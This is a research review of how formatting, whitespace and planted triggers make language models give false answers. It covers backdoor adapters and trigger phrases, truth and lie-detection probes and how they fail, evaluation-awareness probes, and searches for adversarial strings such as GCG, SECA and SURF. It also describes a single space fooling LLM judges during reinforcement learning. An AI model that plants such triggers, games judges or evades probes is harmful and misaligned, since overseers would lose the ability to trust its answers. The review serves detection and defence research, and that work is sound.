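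Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty with Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either correct or incorrect mathematics. On requests to provide facts, the model's honesty score was 56.9 after the correct data and 34.3 after the incorrect data. Training on incorrect medical advice had a similar effect. But the incorrect mathematics did not lower honesty on requests for disinformation.

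A small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues added 1% misaligned medical examples to an ordinary dataset, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score fell 25% below the original model's, while Llama's fell 8%. They did not test whether a format could switch the dishonesty on and off. Their findings and the Python results together make this plausible, but no experiment here combined the two setups.

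### Planted triggers for false answers

Researchers have trained models to give false answers in response to an ordinary cue. The benchmark Liars' Bench includes 12 adapters, three for each of four open models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior. Each of these makes its model give wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage when the prompt contains a certain kind of greeting, first name or time of day.

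In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested all 12 on 200 prompts with the cue and 200 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the cue, then with it.

| Model | Greeting | First name | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.5 → 81.0 | 97.5 → 51.5 | 97.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 → 27.5 | 57.5 → 52.5 | 96.5 → 3.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 85.5 → 11.0 | 98.0 → 6.5 | 95.5 → 5.0 |
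| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.5 → 40.5 | 97.0 → 6.0 | 98.0 → 5.0 |

The greeting had only a weak effect on Gemma, which still answered 81% of the questions correctly, but it made Llama get most of them wrong. The first-name adapter damaged Llama even when the cue was absent. A planted trigger therefore may not be reliable or well hidden.

Some of these scores are too low to come from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Llama was right only 3.5% of the time with the time cue, so it must still have been using information about which answer was correct.

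The models' own ratings complicate this account. Asad and colleagues asked each model how likely its answer was to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the six adapters that worked as intended and gave usable ratings, the average for false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. In a separate experiment, three other models that were told to lie rated their false answers at about 0.05 to 0.12. Qwen2.5 with the first-name cue rated its false answers at 0.87, almost the same as the 0.89 it gave its correct answers without the cue.

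Such a model could count as lying or as mistaken, depending on whether the cue is present when a tester checks its belief. Without the cue, the model's stated belief contradicts the false answer, but with the cue, the model affirms that answer. Asad and colleagues treat the adapters with high ratings as mistaken, writing that these models behave as though they believe what training has installed. But the training may also have affected the ratings, so a model's self-report cannot show whether it is lying or mistaken.

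The exact cues are unclear because two papers list different ones. Asad and colleagues list a female name, an informal greeting and a morning time. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists a male name, a formal greeting and an afternoon or evening time. In either case, the cues are ordinary words and times that are irrelevant to the question, not whitespace or markup.

An arbitrary phrase can also serve as a trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. When the backdoor worked, the phrase made the model follow the wrong suggestion nearly every time, while accuracy without the phrase stayed at about 88%.

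Khilar also developed a way to recover part of a trigger from a model's weights without running the model. The method found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But it discards punctuation and short fragments before selecting a candidate, so it could easily miss a trigger made only of formatting. An attacker could also defeat it by training the model to hide the signal, without weakening the backdoor.

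### Triggers that a reader may not notice

Backdoor designers have long looked for triggers that people don't notice. The overview *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, changed characters, writing styles and sentence structures among the methods. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced letters with look-alike characters. The word looks the same to a person, but the model receives different tokens, much as it does when a space is added.

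Li and colleagues also tested machine-written sentences as triggers. With these two methods, their attacks succeeded 91% of the time on a question-answering model that had trained on 92,024 normal examples and was then updated with only 27 poisoned ones. This shows that triggers a reader would overlook can work with very few poisoned examples, though language models in 2021 were much weaker than today's chatbots.

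*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger based on the length of the input rather than on particular words or characters. When the input reaches a certain length, the model misbehaves, for example by revealing its system prompt. In principle, an attacker could reach that length by adding spaces or line breaks, if the tokenizer preserves them. The attack aims to leak secrets and produce malicious output, so it does not show that length can trigger a false answer.

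*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampering with a model's chat template can also produce false answers. The method inserts a hidden instruction, however, so it does not depend on formatting alone.

None of these studies trained a model to give false answers whenever it saw a particular pattern of whitespace, but there are good reasons to think this would work. A model receives a lone space or an unusual run of line breaks as tokens, just as it receives a greeting, and models have been trained to give false answers in response to greetings, times and arbitrary phrases. The LaTeX experiment shows that a model can also learn to react to markup that adds no meaning.

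Whitespace would have practical drawbacks as a trigger. A common pattern, such as two line breaks, would appear in many ordinary prompts, so users would soon notice the false answers. A rare pattern would be better hidden but might not reach the model, because some tokenizers collapse repeated spaces and some software cleans up text before sending it. A simple, direct test would be to repeat the Liars' Bench training with a rare sequence of spaces in place of the greeting, then measure how often the model gives false answers with and without that sequence.

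## Measurements inside the model

A false answer in a new layout doesn't by itself show whether the model failed to retrieve the correct answer or retrieved it and gave a different one. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token while producing an answer.

If formatting changes only a model's answers, the model's activations should separate true statements from false ones equally well in the original and new layouts, even on questions where the answer changes. A false answer would then be closer to dishonesty, and a monitor that reads activations might catch it. If formatting also changes what the model represents as true, the separation should weaken in the new layout, most of all on questions the model gets wrong. A false answer would then be closer to a mistake, and the monitor would probably miss it.

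### How a truth probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For a truth probe, they give the model statements already labeled true or false and record the activations at the last token of each statement. They take these from one layer, which is one of the dozens of processing steps that a model runs in sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this yields a list h of 4,096 numbers per statement. The simplest probe learns a weight for each number and computes

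p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

The probe does not change the model. Its weights w define a direction in the model's activation space, and the further a statement's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true.

The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means that the probe rates every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the order is completely reversed.

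Researchers can test a new layout with the old probe frozen or refitted on statements in that layout. A frozen probe may fail merely because the truth signal now lies along a different direction. If a refitted probe fails too, the signal has probably become weaker or harder to read.

### Typos, punctuation and word order

In the largest test of this kind, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They altered statements from four collections by adding one to five typos, inserting a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters, or rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They also negated the statements and translated them into French and Spanish. They refitted the probes on each altered version and also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct.

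On simple true-or-false statements, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, which Haller and colleagues measured by perplexity. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They chart the individual scores and summarize the fall as the slope of AUC against perplexity. The table gives these slopes for a probe made of a small neural network, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

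| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The slopes do not show how many points of AUC a model lost. The study calls them standardized, but with a single predictor a standardized slope cannot go below −1, so they must be on some other scale. Comparing slopes between models is also risky because larger models tend to have lower perplexity on all text, so the same fall in AUC may be spread over a narrower range of perplexity and look steeper. This may partly explain why the 70B model seems the most fragile. When the models were asked directly, the 70B model's performance declined less steeply than the 8B model's on three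 of the four collections.

Gemma's nearly flat slopes may not mean that its knowledge is robust, because a probe that never worked would also produce a flat slope. With the simplest type of probe, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 and an error of 0.00 on all four collections, as one would expect if every probe were stuck at the same score.

The evidence on punctuation alone is thin. Haller and colleagues compare the types of change only for Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements. There, stray punctuation lowered the AUC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, as typos and Yoda's word order did, but the study gives no separate figure for punctuation. Adding a mark after every fifth character also breaks up most words, so it is closer to damaging the text than to formatting it, and the researchers consider such noise unlikely in ordinary use. They did not test line breaks, extra spaces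 or markdown.

The study suggests that badly garbled text degrades the model's internal representation as well as its answer. The signal declined about as steeply on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form, so the decline was not limited to facts the model did not know. But the researchers picked the layer that worked best on the original text and used the same layer for the altered text, so a stronger signal may have survived in another layer. They also did not check whether the statements with a weakened signal were the ones the model now misjudged.

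*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the effect of a milder change, adding either of two control prompts that matched the length of a prompt asking the model to judge truth. Refitted probes still found a truth direction with both control prompts, but in most layers it differed from the direction found without a prompt. The added text seems to have moved the truth signal without erasing it, and a researcher using a frozen probe could mistake such a move for a loss.

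### Attention and delimiters

The layout of a prompt can also affect which parts of it a model uses. Su and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B look up a key in a list of examples and return the matching value. Its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the delimiter between the examples. Replacing a space with a line break raised the correct key's score by 25% relative to the other keys, a difference too consistent to be chance (t = 15.59).

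Su and colleagues call this an attention score, but they measured it by feature ablation, which removes or replaces part of the input and measures how much the output changes, rather than from the model's attention weights. The result therefore shows that the correct key had more influence on the output when line breaks separated the examples. This is almost bound to happen when a model gets more answers right, since it can only find the right value by using the right key. The measurement is consistent with line breaks helping the model find the relevant example, but it does not show how they help. A failed lookup also means that the model did not find the information, which is not evidence that it represented the right value and reported another.

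A token with little meaning can still attract a lot of attention, because the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens must add up to one. If nothing in the text is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere. Suppose four irrelevant words each have a raw score of 0 and a delimiter has a raw score of 5. The delimiter then receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) ≈ 97%

of the attention, and the four words share the rest. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the delimiter study, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the units that compute these weights. Delimiters can also act as sinks.

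Replacing one delimiter with another could therefore redirect attention throughout a prompt. The survey lists hallucination among the problems that sinks worsen, but neither group tested whether changing a delimiter leads to fabrication in this way.

### Probes that respond to layout

A probe learns whatever feature best predicts its labels. If true and false examples differ in layout as well as in truth, the probe may learn the layout. This problem has affected research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness matters for honesty because a model that recognizes a test could behave better during the test than in ordinary use.

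*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes that had learned to distinguish exam questions from chat messages. Exam questions have a rigid layout and chat messages do not, so Devbunova had an AI model rewrite chat messages as exam-style questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as evaluation prompts in a casual style. The probe used activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in the study, and the table shows how many prompts of each kind it classified as evaluation.

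| Training of the probe | Exam, exam layout | Exam, casual layout | Chat, casual layout | Chat, exam layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and chat only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe's output tracked the layout almost perfectly. Rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the exam questions and chat messages used in training.

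Training on all four kinds of prompt stopped layout from deciding the result, but it does not prove that the new probe detects evaluation. All the casual evaluation prompts came from one dialogue collection, so the probe could have scored 100% by recognizing that collection's style. It is also debatable whether a model is wrong to represent the rewritten chat messages as tests, since a question with four answer options looks like a test to a person too.

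*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that the direction depends on how researchers build it. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and followed each with the same tasks. For each of the 36 pairs, Noël computed a direction from the difference in average activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Across ten open models, directions from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. In one family of four models, the choice of introductions determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested.

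These introductions differ in meaning, so the comparison doesn't test formatting alone. Another of Noël's results, on small processing choices that published descriptions of the method often leave out, comes closer to doing so. These choices include whether to discard whitespace tokens before averaging, which line-ending convention to use and which layers to include. Twelve plausible combinations accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single factor. In the basic analysis, the models themselves accounted for 0.8%. Whitespace can thus affect the measurement as well as the model, though Noël's figure doesn't separate its effect from those of the other choices.

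Noël also found that a classifier that counted words, without access to a model, separated the two classes in the standard test set with an AUC of 0.993. A high probe score on that set is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything about evaluation.

### When a probe mistakes obedience for honesty

Lie detectors have a similar weakness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that asks a question such as "What is 7+6?" and requires the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule by using round brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the existing probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually rated the correctly formatted falsehood as more honest than the badly formatted truth. The exception scored 0.96 but ranked the answers completely backwards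 on another test.

In Usman's experiment, a probe with this flaw would tend to rate GPT-5.5's invented public mood as honest and Haiku 4.5's refusal to fill in the form as a lie.

Von Klinski and colleagues largely fixed the problem by changing the training data. They added questions where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so that whether an answer followed the instructions no longer predicted whether it was true. The resulting probe scored 1.00 on the bracket test, although its training examples had nothing to do with brackets. They expect that probes still confuse truth with other, unidentified features.

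Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why a low score is easy to misread. In Jayabahu's game, a model receives a secret value of 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies cannot tell them apart. With a rival, they are always opposites. The same probe's two scores on rivals must therefore satisfy

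AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the prescribed answer.

In a Gemma 2 9B model trained to deceive rivals, such a probe scored 0.006 for the truth, as if the model had inverted its representation of the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth. However, the prompt had stated the secret value, and the probe may only have detected a stored copy of it.

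Refitting can also create false alarms. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B the same game under 14 other system prompts. Probes refitted on allies for each prompt scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals, while a single frozen probe never scored below 0.875. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. Haller's probes avoid this problem because they were tested on the same kind of statement they were trained on. But frozen probes aren't always better. Some of Jayabahu's scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work out the value instead of reading it.

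### Controls for layout

An experiment on formatting should include equal numbers of true and false statements in every layout, so that the layout cannot predict the label. It should also vary obedience separately from truth. Training the probe on several layouts and testing it on an unseen one would show whether it has learned something more general. Even a simple change of prompt can affect a probe's performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), reducing the prompt to little more than a question and its options lowered the AUC of one kind of probe by 8.1 points, though probes transferred from another model lost only about one point.

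Reporting both frozen and refitted scores would help distinguish a truth signal that has moved from one that has disappeared. Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the visible text is also useful, because *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's written answer matched or beat probes in ordinary text generation. A successful probe therefore does not by itself prove that a model's internal state contains information missing from its answer.

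None of the studies described here applied all these controls to whitespace or markdown, so it remains open whether ordinary formatting changes what a model represents as true.

### Does a required form change what the model knows?

Usman argues that models fabricate in required forms out of compliance, without any change in their knowledge. This is the most likely explanation for GPT-5.5, because the model almost always reported that evidence was missing when the format allowed it. But Usman examined only outputs, which would look the same whether the model detected the lack of evidence while filling in the required form and invented a mood anyway, or the form led it to choose one without assessing the evidence.

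The claim hardly applies to most of the open models, which showed little sign of recognizing the missing evidence even in prose.

A probe for answerability, rather than truth, could test the claim. Researchers would train it to distinguish posts whose replies answer the question from posts that leave it unanswerable, using equal numbers of both in each answer format. They would then apply it to the activations just before the model writes the sentiment. If the probe worked as well in required forms as in prose, the activations would still contain the information that the evidence was missing. If it failed in required forms at every layer, even after refitting, the form would have changed more than whether the model reports missing evidence.

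Such a probe could score well just by detecting whether the prompt contains any replies, so some of the unanswerable posts should have visible replies about something else. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) shows that this concern is real, because a baseline that used no model's activations scored almost as well as the answerability probe on one standard test set.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted whether a model would refuse or invent an answer 7.4 percentage points better than the words of the prompt did. But a required format changes that decision by design, so a change in the output of a probe for it would not show what the model knows.

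A probe could score perfectly on answerability even if the model doesn't use that information. When Jayabahu pushed a deceptive Gemma model's activations along the direction of a probe that detected the truth perfectly, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A stronger test would amplify the answerability signal and check whether the model then chose the escape value more often or refused to fill in the form.

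Only OpenAI could run these tests on GPT-5.5, because outsiders have no access to its activations. Among the open models, Gemma 4 E4B is a reasonable candidate. It declined to invent a reaction in about 14 of its 40 prose answers but in none of the required forms. The posts it declined on in prose would be the informative ones, and a proper test would need many more of them. For closed models, an outsider could still ask the model, after it completes the form, whether the post showed any replies. A correct answer would only weakly support Usman's view, since the model could reread the post before answering.

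## How triggers are found, and whether they transfer

An attacker must first find a formatting change that works. One that worked on many models would be especially dangerous, because the attacker could find it on an open model and use it against a closed one. Search methods differ in the access they need and in what they are likely to miss.

| Search method | Access it needs | What it is likely to miss |
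|---|---|---|
| Trying a list of characters | Replies | Combinations, and anything not on the list |
| Sampling layouts from a grammar | Replies | Layouts that the grammar cannot produce |
| Gradient search | The model's weights | Harmful replies that do not begin as expected |
| Searching for rewordings (SECA) | Probabilities of answer tokens | Edits to whitespace or markup |
| Searching over described features (SURF) | Replies | Features too small to put into words |

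### Accidents and lists

Lin and colleagues discovered the appended space through an error in another experiment. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes an accidental discovery. The team was training a model by reinforcement learning, with a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, judging whether each answer matched a reference answer. The training collapsed as the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opener such as "Solution", and the judge kept marking them correct. The team then found that a single blank space or a colon could also pass as a correct answer.

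When a judge accepts a blank answer, its verdict is false, though this is more likely a mistake than a lie. Giving the judge a blank answer also differs from adding a space to a real one, because a blank answer has no content.

When a trigger is found by accident, the next step is to try similar ones. Lin and colleagues tested other whitespace and a standard list of punctuation marks at the end of the template, and some marks worked as well as the space or better on particular models. Testing such a list takes little compute, but the number of candidates quickly becomes unmanageable when characters are combined. With 40 characters there are 64,000 possible three-character strings, each of which could go in many places in a prompt.

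Sclar and colleagues sample from the possibilities instead. Their tool, FormatSpread, has a grammar of plausible layouts that covers separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of items. It draws a few hundred layouts and then decides which to test further. For each layout i, it draws a guess at the accuracy,

θᵢ ~ Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of questions tried so far in that layout, Sᵢ is the number answered correctly, and α and β encode a starting estimate. It tests the layout with the highest guess on a few more questions, updates the counts and repeats. A second pass looks for the lowest accuracy in the same way. Most of the effort thus goes to layouts that might be the best or the worst. With 320 layouts and 40,000 evaluations per task, the gap that this search found for GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points over 53 tasks and a maximum of 56.2. The average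 cost was under $10 per task.

Searching for a harmful layout step by step seems to work poorly. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times, as it often would if similar layouts had similar effects. This happened in 32.4% of multiple-choice cases and 33.6% of other cases, while a random ordering of the three scores would give 33.3%. Each score came from only 250 questions, so noise may have hidden some regularity, but an attacker still cannot count on small changes to turn a slightly harmful layout into a very harmful one.

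The outcome of a search can also depend on how the searcher scores replies. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options. When they checked the written replies instead, accuracy was higher with the colons (61.2%) than without them (33.2%). FormatSpread accepts any numerical score, including a fabrication rate, but they used it to study accuracy.

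### Gradient search

A gradient search uses a model's weights to estimate which token changes would help an attack succeed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends filler tokens to a harmful request and sets a target opening for the reply, such as "Sure, here is". At each step, it estimates how substituting each token would change the probability of that opening, tests a batch of promising substitutions and keeps the best. The finished string usually looks like gibberish.

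Lin and colleagues used GCG, a search method with full access to the model, to look for a single-token trigger for Vicuna-7B, after changing the code so that it could choose a space. The search kept switching between tokens over 100 steps, so they tested the five it had chosen most often. With these tokens, Vicuna gave harmful replies to 12% to 81% of requests, compared with 3% when nothing was added and 100% with the space, whose effect had been discovered by accident.

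GCG probably misses the added space because it searches for tokens that make a target opening, such as "Sure, here is", more probable. The space leads Vicuna to begin a numbered list, which does little to raise that probability. Lin and colleagues suggest that a broader measure of harm might make the search effective. One could also search for a single token without gradients. Vicuna's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so trying every one on 100 requests would take about 3.2 million replies, which is a lot of compute but feasible.

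### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, searched for false answers instead of forbidden ones. Their method rewords a multiple-choice question so that the model becomes more likely to choose a wrong option. For example, it could replace a question about the value of p in 24 = 2p with one that asks which number gives 24 when doubled. If x₀ is the original question, x a rewording and y* the most likely wrong option, SECA tries to

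maximize log P(y* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X.

P(y* | x) is the probability that the target model chooses the wrong option. SE equals 1 only if a checking model, GPT-4.1-Mini, finds that the original and reworded questions imply each other, that the rewording adds and omits nothing important, and that the meaning and the correct answer are unchanged. X contains the rewordings that GPT-4.1-Nano generates. Liang and colleagues assume these are fluent because a language model wrote them.

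In each round, the proposing model rewrites the best rewordings so far, and the search keeps only versions that make the wrong option more probable than the current best does. The checking model then removes any that change the meaning. For most target models, the search converged within 30 rounds. The search needs the probabilities of the target's answer tokens but not its weights.

The test used 347 exam questions that all the target models had originally answered correctly. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 30 attempts produced a wrong option with an explanation that a judging model rated as false or unfaithful to the question. The table gives the success rates in percent.

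| Model | Original question | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2 | 80.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 | 81.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2 | 36.9 | 0.6 |

Asking the original question 30 times already produced many failures. If all questions were equally difficult, a 48.2% failure rate over 30 attempts would mean an error in about 2.2% of single attempts, and 80.3% would mean about 5.3%. SECA's effect is real, but a single reworded question would cause an error far less often than the table suggests. GCG scored low because its appended filler made the wrong option so unlikely at the start that the search never recovered, so its scores don't show how well gradient search works in general.

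Some of SECA's rewordings may also have changed the question. Two people who reviewed a sample agreed with only 77% and 68% of the checking model's approvals.

Applying these results to pure formatting is an extrapolation, because SECA changes the wording. The model that proposes its candidates writes fluent sentences and is unlikely to suggest a stray tab. Someone could replace that model with a program that edits only whitespace and markup, which would make the error-prone check of meaning mostly unnecessary. But SECA builds each round on the best candidates from the previous one, which helps only if small changes to a good candidate tend to produce other good ones. Sclar and colleagues found little evidence of this for layouts.

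### From multiple choice to open answers

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, August 2026) extends SECA to open-ended questions about a given passage. The attacker may change the question but not the passage. One version of the search raises the probability of the reply "Unable to answer". Another needs only the model's replies, which a judging model scores for faithfulness to the passage.

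The table gives results for the version that needs only replies. Each figure is the percentage of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful after a rewording the judge considered equivalent.

| Model | Financial filings | General topics | Passages with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0 | 14.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
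| GPT-5-chat | 16.3 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

The last column has the highest rates but is the least relevant to honesty. Its passages are written to contradict common knowledge, so a model can count as unfaithful for telling the truth. According to one passage, the facial tumor disease of Tasmanian devils is not infectious. After a rewording found by another of the tested methods, MiniMax M2.1 correctly called the disease a transmissible cancer, and the study lists this as a successful attack.

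Few successful attacks produced fabrications. With the version of SECA used for the table, a classifier found unsupported or invented content in 10.7% of successful attacks, invalid reasoning in 28.7% and abstentions in 22.7%. With the version that aimed for "Unable to answer", 5.9% contained invented content and 56.4% were abstentions, which may be false denials but are not invented facts.

Sharma and colleagues also tested SRA, a method that comes closer to a formatting search because it leaves the question intact and appends at most three tokens. On five open models, it succeeded in 6% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, Llama 3.2 1B correctly named the first suspected cause of an earthquake, but when the question ended with a stray "A", it continued as if the question were multiple choice, listed options up to D and picked a wrong one. A lone space has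 a similar effect on Vicuna, since in both cases a tiny addition suggests a different kind of text. However, SRA can append any token, and a letter that looks like an answer option carries some meaning. Restricting SRA to whitespace and markup would make it a direct test of formatting.

### Starting from the failure

SURF, a tool built by Murray and colleagues, starts from a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user without good reason, and looks for prompts that cause it. It works as follows:

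1. As with TURF, a language model sums up Tülu 3's training prompts in short phrases, such as "asks for a yes or no". These phrases are the features that SURF can combine.
2. SURF draws up to five features at random, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The target model replies, and a judging model scores each reply from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
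4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses them to decide which features to draw more often in the next round.

The weight of a feature a is the sum of the scores of all the saved prompts that contain it:

w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ],

where sⱼ is the score of prompt j, Aⱼ is its set of features, and the bracket equals 1 if a is in that set and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum of all weights gives the probability of drawing the feature.

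Suppose SURF has saved three prompts. The first has features a and b and scored 90, the second has b and c and scored 70, and the third has only c and scored 40. The weights are then 90 for a, 160 for b and 110 for c, so SURF draws b 160/360 ≈ 44% of the time, c 31% and a 25%. Because the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, a feature can gain weight just by being common. Here c outranks a, even though the prompts with c scored 55 on average and the one with a scored 90.

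Murray and colleagues ran SURF on seven models and examined 75 of the top prompts for each model. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that led to an unwarranted contradiction.

| Tülu 3 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 mini | Gemini 3 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 52 | 39 | 23 | 13 | 12 | 9 |

Haiku's 52% means that it contradicted the user on 39 of 75 prompts, which a search had selected for causing this failure. SURF may try as many as 108,000 prompts to find those 75, with 360 prompts per round, up to 20 rounds and typically 15 searches in parallel. These figures cannot be used to estimate the failure rate on ordinary prompts, which could be far lower. They also allow only a rough comparison between models, because Opus's 9% could reflect a more reliable model or a less successful search.

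The failures did not depend on exact wording. Murray and colleagues wrote 20 variants of each of the top 45 prompts from their searches and collected 100 replies to each variant. For most types of failure, the variants' average failure rate was in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original prompts.

SURF can find only features that a language model puts into words. It could discover that LaTeX or a request for a one-word answer causes trouble, but a double space would probably never appear in its list of features.

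### Exact strings on other models

Early results suggested that strings found on one model would work on many others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported that strings optimized on two Vicuna models succeeded in 87.9% of cases on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether triggers transfer, using 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. On average, the strings had no effect on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B or one of the Starling models. Strings did not transfer between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B in either direction. They transferred much better to new requests on the same model. For models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, most strings also worked on harmful requests from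 five other test sets. Models trained on preferences between replies were far more resistant, even to strings optimized on them.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the early optimism about transfer. The 2023 study looked for refusal phrases, whereas Meade and colleagues used a model trained to detect harmful content. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that weaker judges greatly overestimate transfer.

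These strings are visible gibberish. Zhao and colleagues ran the best transfer test for whitespace, giving the same empty answers to 12 judging models on five datasets. The table shows the percentage of times some of these judges accepted a single blank space as correct.

| Judge | General questions | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | High-school mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
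| Llama 3 70B | 76.8 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.7 | 89.0 | 70.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9.4 | 35.9 | 29.0 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3 | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 57.7 | 56.2 |

The blank space worked on every judge in the table for at least one dataset, but one judge's results don't predict another's. Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted it on general questions but accepted it more than half the time on olympiad problems, so testing Claude only on general questions would have missed the vulnerability. Qwen2.5 72B accepted it more often on general questions than on olympiad problems.

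Ordinary layouts transfer even less well. Sclar and colleagues tested whether the layout in a pair that lowered one model's accuracy more also lowered a second model's accuracy more. The order was the same for 57% of pairs between Llama 2 7B and 13B, 56% between Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, and 61% between Falcon 7B and its instruction-trained version, compared with 50% expected by chance. Many pairs probably differed too little for their order to mean much, so the single worst layout found for one model might transfer somewhat better than these averages suggest.

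### What predicts transfer

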